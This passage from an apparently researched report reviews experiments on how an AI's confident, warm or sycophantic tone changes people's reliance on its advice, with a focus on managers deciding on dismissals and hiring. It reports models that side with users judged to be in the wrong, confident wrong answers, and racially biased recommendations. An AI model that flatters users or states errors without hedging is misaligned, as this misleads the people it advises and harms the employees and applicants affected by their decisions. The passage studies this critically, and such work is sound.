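People may not make better decisions even if they pay attention to an AI's confidence in the right way. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and co-authors in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high rather than low confidence. Their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

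Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment on hedging shows most clearly how much depends on where the hedges go. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from their puzzle task, in which an AI tries to pick out the piece a person has described. Participants had to say whether the AI had chosen the right piece and how they would respond. When they saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices.

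The researchers then rewrote the messages for another group, adding a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen and, when the choice was wrong, a hedge. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong choices but still accepted 74% of the right ones. Part of the improvement came from the descriptions, which helped people notice that the AI had picked the wrong piece, but the hedges were especially helpful.

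The researchers knew which choices were wrong, so they could place the hedges more accurately than any real AI could. To see what a real system might achieve, they showed another group messages hedged according to the model's own reported uncertainty. That uncertainty was hardly better than chance at identifying errors. Given one wrong choice and one right choice, it was higher for the wrong one only about 55% of the time. People who saw these hedges took them seriously but did not make better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedging can do more harm than good. The participants judged recordings rather than working with the AI, so people might react differently in a live task.

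These results count against simply telling an AI to sound less certain. Suppose it adds "I may be wrong about this" to a sound recommendation to keep one employee, then uses the wrong person's records to recommend dismissing another, without any hedge. A manager who responds sensibly to the hedging will double-check the sound recommendation and accept the mistaken one.

### Can an AI's confidence make a manager surer of herself?

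A confident AI may change how sure people are of their own judgement as well as how often they follow its advice. Koch reviews a randomised experiment by Li and co-authors in which people's confidence in their own judgements tracked the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained surer of themselves after the researchers took the AI away. Telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

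If the same thing happens to managers, it could weaken the checks that usually follow a first decision. A manager who has taken on the AI's certainty about a dismissal may see no need to ask a colleague for a second opinion or give the employee another chance to explain, as a manager with doubts might. She may also tell an appeal panel that she was sure of her decision, without realising how much of that certainty came from the AI.

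People can also overrate their own work when they use an AI. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and co-authors, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about 3 points higher than would otherwise be expected, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The researchers did not vary how confident the model sounded, so the results don't show that its tone made people overconfident.

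### Did ChatGPT's authority mislead executives?

Most of these experiments used volunteers with no particular management experience. But *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. They forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT while others discussed the question with their peers, and everyone made a second forecast.

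The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate than their initial ones, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is "authority bias", meaning that the executives gave ChatGPT too much weight because it sounded authoritative. Others include the AI's reliance on past trends, its lack of emotional caution and the social dynamics of the peer groups.

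Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. To isolate the effect of tone, they would have had to give some executives a forecast in confident language and others the same forecast with hedges. Instead, they compared ChatGPT with a conversation among colleagues, which differs in many ways besides tone. For example, an executive might worry about looking foolish if she made an extreme forecast in front of colleagues, but not when typing to a chatbot.

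The content of ChatGPT's advice could also explain the result. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested language models' forecasts of stock returns. The forecasts relied too much on recent trends continuing, were too optimistic, and gave ranges that were too narrow. An executive who asked such a model about a rising stock would probably be told that it would keep rising. If she took the advice, she would become more optimistic and give too narrow a range, even if the forecast was worded modestly.

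The finding on accuracy also depends on the price of one stock at the end of one month. If Nvidia's shares had soared, the optimists would have been more accurate than the cautious groups. The sample of nearly 300 participants doesn't fix this, because they were all forecasting the same event. The changes in optimism and confidence are better evidence, since they don't depend on what the stock did. They suggest that consulting an AI can move experienced managers in a different direction from consulting colleagues, which would matter if managers began to ask an AI about dismissals instead of human resources.

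### How often do people follow wrong answers?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", the researchers' term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the problem altogether, but their experiments measured overreliance.

Shaw and Nave used questions that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions and could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others,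 with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom did not have the chatbot. In the second, some of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it.

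| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Without a bonus and feedback, people followed roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, they chose to consult it on a little over half of the questions. Counting every question on which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, whether or not they consulted it, people followed it about 42% of the time. The people who asked for help may also have been those most unsure of the answer.

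The figures make the chatbot look more influential than it was, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then heard the same from the chatbot would count as having followed it. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they consulted the chatbot, so no one can calculate how often it changed their minds.

A fairer measure of the harm is the difference in accuracy between people with and without the chatbot. In the first experiment, people without it answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it scored 31.5% on questions where it was set to be wrong, about 14 percentage points lower, and 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right, about 25 points higher. If the two kinds of question were equally common, people with the chatbot averaged about 51%, so the chatbot, like Skitka's flight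 aid, helped more than it hurt.

The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the questions, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just followed the chatbot several times.

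Shaw and Nave attribute people's deference partly to the chatbot's fluent, confident answers, but they did not test this explanation. The chatbot stated its wrong answers confidently, and no group received the same answers with hedges. The result shows how often people follow a confident AI that is wrong, but not how much its confidence contributed.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. They may, but the participants came from a university laboratory and an online recruitment site, and nobody's job depended on their answers. Managers might follow an AI more than these participants did, or less. Anyone can check the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, yet many participants didn't, and personnel decisions are harder to check. But a manager who is about to dismiss someone has a stronger reason to check than a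 volunteer does.

The time limit made people less accurate, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it changed how well they distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. The bonus and feedback made people better at telling good advice from bad. They cut the share of wrong answers that people followed from 80.0% to 57.7%, and slightly raised the share of right answers that people followed.

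Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers, and they answered 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so they can't tell which of the two made the difference. An employer could reward managers for careful decisions but would struggle to reproduce the feedback. Participants learned within seconds whether they had been right, whereas a manager who dismisses the wrong person may find out months later from a tribunal, or never.

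## Do people follow an AI more, and err more, when it sounds caring?

A caring tone is no sign that advice is right, so the reason it would make a manager follow an AI more is less obvious than for a confident tone.

One possible reason is that people enjoy dealing with a friendly adviser and may follow the advice for that reason alone. Their enjoyment has nothing to do with the quality of the advice, so it should make them follow both right and wrong advice more often.

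People may also take warmth as a sign of good intentions. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, draw on a theory that people judge one another mainly by warmth and competence, where warmth covers friendliness and good intentions. Managers benefit from knowing whether a human adviser means well, since a colleague with a grudge might mislead them on purpose. But if an AI has mixed up two employees' records, its advice is wrong however kindly it is worded.

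A third possibility is that a manager finds it awkward to contradict an AI that has just been kind to her, so she goes along with a recommendation she doubts. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites a long line of research in which people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it.

Warmth could also make a manager less likely to follow the advice, if she thinks a cheerful adviser is less competent or suspects flattery.

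To test these ideas, researchers have to keep stated trust, agreement and error apart, because warmth could change one without changing the others.

### Do people say they trust a caring AI more?

Kadambi and colleagues had 115 people, with an average age of 21, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after every two exchanges.

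Trust in the chatbot rose by about 2.3 points between minimal and maximal competence, but by only 0.6 points between minimal and maximal warmth. Almost all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels.

The comparison between warmth and competence depends on how strongly the researchers varied each. A chatbot with minimal competence may be close to useless, and no employer would choose it. A manager is more likely to use a system that already seems competent, and warmth may still affect trust in that system. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two qualities, which suggests that warmth increased trust by a similar amount whether or not the chatbot was competent.

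The other participants talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of apparent empathy. Cognitive empathy means recognising what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. An AI would sound cognitively empathetic if it told a manager that she seems torn between being fair to an employee and being fair to his team, and affectively empathetic if it told her that reading her message was painful. Maximal cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point over the minimal level, while affective empathy had no detectable effect. A manager may reasonably think that an AI which describes her problem accurately has understood it, but she can't learn anything about its judgement from a display of shared pain.

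These trust ratings came from people who had no decision to make. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions as well as trust. In the experiment, 64 people played investors and discussed companies with a language model. Some compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. The researchers scored each adviser by how closely the participants' ranking of the companies matched a financial expert's.

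In a study by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants preferred an extroverted adviser and reported more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite this as evidence that people trust warm models despite worse guidance. But the study changed several traits at once. The extroverted adviser was also told to be agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and the other adviser was given the opposite traits. An adviser told to be less conscientious might well give worse advice however warm it sounded. The result shows that people can prefer the worse of two advisers, but warmth may not be the reason.

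### Do people follow a caring AI more?

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues found that warmth alone made an assistant less persuasive. They had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Participants decided whether to set aside money for the project's risks, as experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

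The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but a warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The neutral version reduced people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points more than the warm one did, on a scale from 0 to 100. A warm version that also related its arguments to the participant's job or hobbies was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

The version people saw hardly affected their decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant. These switches show deference but not error, because Yazan and colleagues designed the problem to have no correct answer. Warmth also made no significant difference to stated trust.

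They suggest that the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they tested neither explanation. Their neutral assistant also scored 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared a friendly assistant with a friendlier one. If a little warmth has most of the effect, as the ratings collected by Kadambi and colleagues suggest, this comparison would miss that effect. An employer who buys a commercial chatbot probably faces the same choice, though, because the default is already fairly warm.

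Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people defer more to AI advisers that seem human. Their participants read profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a date again. They made each prediction twice, before and after seeing advice from three AIs that were each right 70% of the time. For 88 participants, the AIs had names, photographs and a conversational tone. The researchers compared them with 89 participants from an earlier part of the study who had seen plain advisers.

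The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the majority of the AIs switched to its answer.

| Prediction | Plain advisers | Human-like advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

Neither these differences nor the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People switched less often when judging a defendant than when guessing an income, whichever advisers they saw. This suggests the seriousness of a decision may matter more than a photograph and a friendly manner.

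The same experiment offers some evidence on whether people feel too awkward to disagree. When Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AIs had felt pushy, answers averaged about 1.0 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and human-like advisers did not score significantly higher. But in the income task, people who felt more pressure from the human-like advisers also switched more often. One participant complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy". A few managers might therefore find it hard to contradict a human-like AI, even if most would not. The experiment did not test compassion, because the human-like advisers had names and photographs but did not comfort anyone.

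### Does warmth lead to more mistakes?

*The Decision to Verify* comes closest to answering this, because it measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed an answer beside each question, and by design three answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants saw plain answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and a friendly offer to continue at the end.

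Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether they checked its answers. Checking seemed to be mostly habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

Warmth affected how often people agreed with wrong answers. The table shows the published estimates as odds ratios. The odds of agreeing are the chance that someone agrees divided by the chance that they don't, and a ratio of 1 means warmth made no difference. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

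| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot relative to the neutral one | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the chatbot was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Agreed when the chatbot was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.3 |
| Answered correctly overall | 1.2 | 0.89 to 1.6 |

Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because it was significant. Warmth probably made people agree more in general, as we would expect if they liked the chatbot more, rather than making wrong answers especially convincing.

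People accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but their accuracy did not detectably fall. This is possible partly because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. People also seem to have agreed more with its right answers, which would offset some of the harm.

The size of the sample limits how much weight this can bear. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

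people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who follow wrong advice when a chatbot is warm rather than neutral, an experiment would need about 384 people in each group, giving one answer each. *The Decision to Verify* had about 100 people in each group, and each of them saw three wrong answers. Three answers from one person provide less information than three answers from different people, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. When a small experiment finds an effect, it also tends to overestimate it. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but the true effect could be much smaller than a doubling of the odds.

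The participants may also have been unusual, because many people abandoned the survey when Yazan and colleagues asked them to install the extension. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

If warmth makes people agree more with everything an AI says, it should reduce mistakes as long as the AI is usually right. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 recommendations are right, and a manager who can't tell which are wrong follows 70% of them and does the opposite on the rest. She makes 62 correct decisions. If a warmer tone leads her to follow 80%, she makes 68.

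The training that made the AI warmer might also have made it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues measured an average loss of about seven points, which would leave this AI with 73 right recommendations. The manager would then make about 64 correct decisions, still slightly more than with the neutral AI, but she would also follow about 22 wrong recommendations, up from 14. If most of those were recommendations to dismiss, more people would lose their jobs by mistake even though she made more correct decisions overall.

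### What happens when the AI takes the user's side?

A caring AI may also mislead a manager by agreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments on sycophantic advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended the writer's actions or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight exchanges. Afterwards, they rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic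 reply, compared with a non-sycophantic one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had views about them. Participants who talked to the sycophantic AI still felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

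Some of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic reply, which agreed with readers who had blamed the writer in the imagined disputes and so may have made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received no advice, so they can't separate that effect from the effect of flattery. It is also easier to call people's conviction a mistake in the imagined disputes, where readers had reached a consensus, than in the real ones, where nobody had heard from the other person.

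The first experiment also tested whether a warm tone made sycophancy more effective. Half of the replies sounded warm and human-like, and half sounded neutral and machine-like. In this advice about a conflict, whether the AI took the person's side affected how far people felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends. Tone made no significant difference to either, whether or not the reply was sycophantic. This evidence is stronger than the trivia experiment's because the sample was much larger and Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately.

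Warmth could still do harm indirectly, since training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. But a manager who asks for a blunter tone to guard against this may get the same endorsement of her views.

Suppose a supervisor tells an AI that an employee walked out mid-shift after a routine instruction, and asks whether to start disciplinary proceedings. She doesn't mention that she had changed his hours the night before, or that he had told her he needed to collect his child. She may not be hiding these details; they may just not seem important to her. The AI can't ask the employee what happened, and if it treats her account as complete, its answer won't reflect what she left out.

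A good adviser would ask a manager what the employee had to say. A sycophantic AI may be less likely to make the manager consider that. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to take that person's perspective into account. The researchers suggest this may be why people became less willing to make amends, but they did not test it.

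The consequences are more serious for a manager than for someone who has quarrelled with a friend. A friend can argue back or walk away, but the supervisor may decide the outcome of a dispute she is part of. She might make amends by apologising for the late change and dropping the proceedings. If the AI has persuaded her that she did nothing wrong, she may instead hold a disciplinary meeting with her mind made up and hear the employee's explanation as an excuse.

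A manager who consults an AI because she wants an impartial opinion may be especially vulnerable to sycophancy. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Whether the researchers had told participants that the reply came from an AI or from a person made no significant difference. People also rated sycophantic replies more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, so the manager may well go back to it about the next dispute.

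Models often side with users whom other people think are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models defended the writer 51% of the time. The posts were chosen for that judgment, so the figure doesn't apply to disputes in general. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models vary widely in how sycophantic they are.

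The experiments also have limits as evidence about managers. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for fairly minor conflicts. Straight afterwards, they measured what people said they would do. A manager may have to speak to human resources and meet the employee before she acts, which gives her time to reconsider. But she might use that time to build a case for the view the AI endorsed.

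### How could researchers test compassion in a dismissal?

None of these experiments varied how compassionate an AI sounded in a decision to hire, discipline or dismiss someone. Their tasks involved trivia, a flood barrier, investments and private quarrels, and warmth often meant praise and emojis. Such cheerfulness would be out of place in advice on a dismissal, and it may affect people quite differently from sympathy. The results therefore do not show whether a compassionate AI makes managers more likely to dismiss someone wrongly.

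A direct test would give experienced managers realistic disciplinary files and an AI's recommendation on each. The researchers would plant errors that the managers could find, such as counting another employee's absences, so that each case had a defensible right answer, as in Skitka's flight simulator. Most of the recommendations should be right, so that the test doesn't overstate the benefit of distrusting the AI in general. The wrong ones should include both recommendations to dismiss the employee and recommendations to keep him, because an AI that expresses concern for him may make leniency more persuasive and dismissal less so.

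The AI could express compassion for the manager, the employee, both or neither. Each manager would see one of these four versions of the advice, all with the same recommendation, reasons and expressed confidence.

| Compassion towards | Example of the added wording |
|---|---|
| Neither | "The file records the death of his father in March." |
| The manager | "The file records the death of his father in March. Decisions like this are hard to make." |
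| The employee | "His father died in March, which must have been very painful for him." |
| Both | "His father died in March, which must have been very painful for him. Decisions like this are hard to make." |

All four versions mention the death so that all the managers learn the same relevant facts. The sympathy for the manager doesn't include calling her patient or fair, because that would test sycophancy as well as compassion. The researchers would also need to add neutral wording to the shorter versions, because length alone can make advice more convincing.

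Some managers should record a decision before seeing the advice and another afterwards, so the researchers can tell whether the advice changed their minds. Others should see the advice straight away, as they might at work, because committing to a first decision could protect people from the effect of tone. The researchers should note whether managers open the attendance records or ask for the employee's account before deciding, and separately measure how much managers say they trust the AI. They would probably need several hundred managers to detect a rise of ten percentage points in the share of wrong recommendations that managers follow.

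Employers would have a reason to want caring wording if it led managers to open the records more often and reject more of the wrong dismissals. If managers instead accepted more of them without opening the records more often, the wording would be making bad recommendations look carefully considered. The same study design would work for hiring, with a rejected applicant in place of the employee, though a manager who has never met the applicant may feel less of the sympathy that the wording appeals to.

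## How do AI recommendations change decisions about job candidates?

Hiring studies have mostly varied what an AI recommends without varying its tone. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people reproduced an AI's racial preferences almost exactly. In another, human resources (HR) and banking professionals followed an AI's recommendations only slightly more than half the time.

### Do people copy an AI's racial preferences?

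Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 adults in the United States whom they had recruited to screen résumés for 16 jobs. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four applicants were qualified: two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. For these four, the researchers picked résumés that other volunteers had rated about equally good. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union.

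Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often White applicants were the majority of those chosen, which should happen about half the time if race makes no difference.

A green tick or a red cross showed whether the AI recommended each applicant. Participants made one decision without an AI, then three with an AI, in random order. In one of these three, a balanced AI recommended one White applicant and one non-White applicant. In another, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. In the remaining one, it had a milder bias, whose strength the researchers based on how often three real language models preferred White applicants. Some participants saw that bias, and others saw an equally strong bias in the opposite direction.

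The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White applicants. High-status jobs included construction manager and nurse practitioner, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI's advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
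| Usually favoured White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always favoured White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Usually favoured the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was mild, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They departed slightly from them only when the AI favoured the same group every time.

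The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with a White majority. About half of the shortlists had one when there was no AI. A press release from the University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, can mislead readers because it describes participants as following the AI's picks around 90% of the time.

We can convert the shortlists into each applicant's chance of an interview. With no racial preference, each qualified applicant would have a 75% chance, since three of the four get through. When the AI always favoured White applicants for high-status jobs, each White applicant had about a 95% chance and each of the others about 55%. Under the milder and more realistic bias, the chances were about 88% and 63%.

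### Was it a mistake to follow the biased AI?

No single participant clearly made a mistake. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so a person who used the ticks to choose among them still picked three suitable people. Following the AI saved time and reduced accuracy little, if at all.

If every recruiter at a company breaks ties with the same biased AI, qualified applicants from one group will keep losing to equally qualified applicants from another. No recruiter would notice this from her own shortlist, because choosing two White applicants and one Black applicant is reasonable when all four candidates are qualified. The employer would have to compare hundreds of shortlists to find the pattern.

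The experiment therefore shows how strongly an AI can influence people who have little reason to prefer one applicant over another, but not that they would reject a clearly better applicant because of a red cross. The unqualified applicant never had a tick, so the AI's recommendations never contradicted the résumés about who was unfit for the job.

People always made the decision without an AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with later decisions. This is less of a concern because people favoured White applicants for high-status jobs 49% of the time both with no AI and with the balanced AI, which appeared in random order alongside the biased ones.

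Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the 2,300 decisions they collected. They removed 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant, and another 429 because the AI had recommended applicants to the first participants at the wrong rate. Some participants chose the unqualified applicant despite a red cross, so excluding those decisions may make the AI look slightly more influential than it was.

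The participants were online volunteers who were paid $8.65 regardless of their choices, and there was no real vacancy. Asked about their experience of hiring and managing people, 39% said they had "a small amount", the most common answer. In an exploratory analysis, people with more experience were no better at resisting the AI, but few online volunteers have screened résumés professionally.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably predict how it affected them. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI always favoured the other group. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4% when a severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the bias was more obvious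 when it matched stereotypes. They cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish applicants and relied on the AI less if they noticed that it was biased.

That may also help explain why earlier experiments disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Wilson and colleagues describe this evidence as inconsistent, citing Peng and co-authors, Bursell and Roumbanis, and others. If people correct mainly for the biases they notice, the result will depend on how visible the researchers made the bias.

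### Did a test of unconscious bias help?

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Faster sorting is supposed to reveal an unconscious association between the paired categories.

Taking the test first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs, and about 13% less likely to favour Asian applicants for low-status jobs. The overall relationship between the test's timing and the status of the job was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. This evidence is weaker than the press release's claim that bias fell by 13% when people took the test first. The press release also suggests that employers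 could use such tests in training.

Even if the effect is real, the test may not make people less likely to follow AI recommendations. Wilson and colleagues found no significant evidence that the timing of the test changed how closely people followed them. Taking the test may simply have made people think about race and status, whether or not an AI was involved. Their scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

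### Did professionals ignore the AI?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in HR and half in banking. The HR professionals chose whom to hire and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

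The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. In the hiring version, they had spent five minutes adding up numbers. An HR professional earned more if the person she hired had done more sums correctly. She chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. She saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers called an interview score.

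About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest had one of two AIs. The "generic" AI used all six characteristics, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality. Both showed a table with pluses and minuses beside each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

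Neither AI had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was clearly better, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was about the same for the fair AI as for the discriminatory one, so the warning seems to have made little difference.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always choosing the applicant with the better grade. Because they rarely did so consistently, the groups with an AI earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

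The AI still changed who got hired. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead and discriminated against Italians. With the fair AI, they still showed a nationality bias but no gender bias.

People can mostly ignore an AI and still become more discriminatory because of it, if its small influence always goes in the same direction. Suppose managers choose between a man and a similar woman 1,000 times. Without an AI they choose the woman 520 times, and with one they choose her 470 times. The AI has changed only one decision in 20, but that is enough to turn a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men.

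The Commission published two short accounts of this research that leave very different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Ten months later, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair. Both are true, because overseers rarely followed either AI and followed both at the same rate. But the later account doesn't mention that they rarely did so, and a reader could easily conclude that professionals obey a discriminatory AI.

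The abstract of the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), also leaves out the rate. These professionals were already so sceptical of AI that they lost money by it, but a policymaker who read only the later summary or this abstract might try to make recruiters more sceptical.

The claim that people ignored the AI because of their own prejudices also needs qualifying. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans did tend to choose them, but about as strongly without an AI as with one. Their prejudices limited what the fair AI could achieve, but using an AI did not increase the influence of those prejudices.

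### Why did the professionals trust their own judgement?

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, and they doubted that it could rate something like an interview. They were more willing to let an AI analyse data than guide a decision, and to accept its help with trivial decisions than with important ones. They also complained that they never found out whether their choices or the AI's were right.

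Recruiters seldom get that feedback at work either, so they can believe for years that they are better than the AI. The interviewees were volunteers from a much larger group, though, and people often give tidier reasons for their decisions than the ones they acted on.

In this task, they had some reason to doubt their own judgment. They knew applicants mainly through broad categories, such as "middle" education, and had to guess who was good at adding up. The AI was trained on results from people who had done those sums, while a recruiter's experience of interviews would have been little use. At work, the recruiter might have the advantage, because they may know things about the job and the team that are not in any AI's data.

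The experiment also shows that whether advice is right depends on the employer's aim. The generic AI was worth following if the aim was to hire the person who would do the most sums, but some of its grades were wrong, even when they predicted performance, if the aim was to avoid treating applicants differently because of their gender or nationality. In the interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An employer that simply tells recruiters to follow accurate advice has therefore not told them what to do when an accurate prediction depends on an applicant's gender.

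### Do recruiters try less hard when the AI is better?

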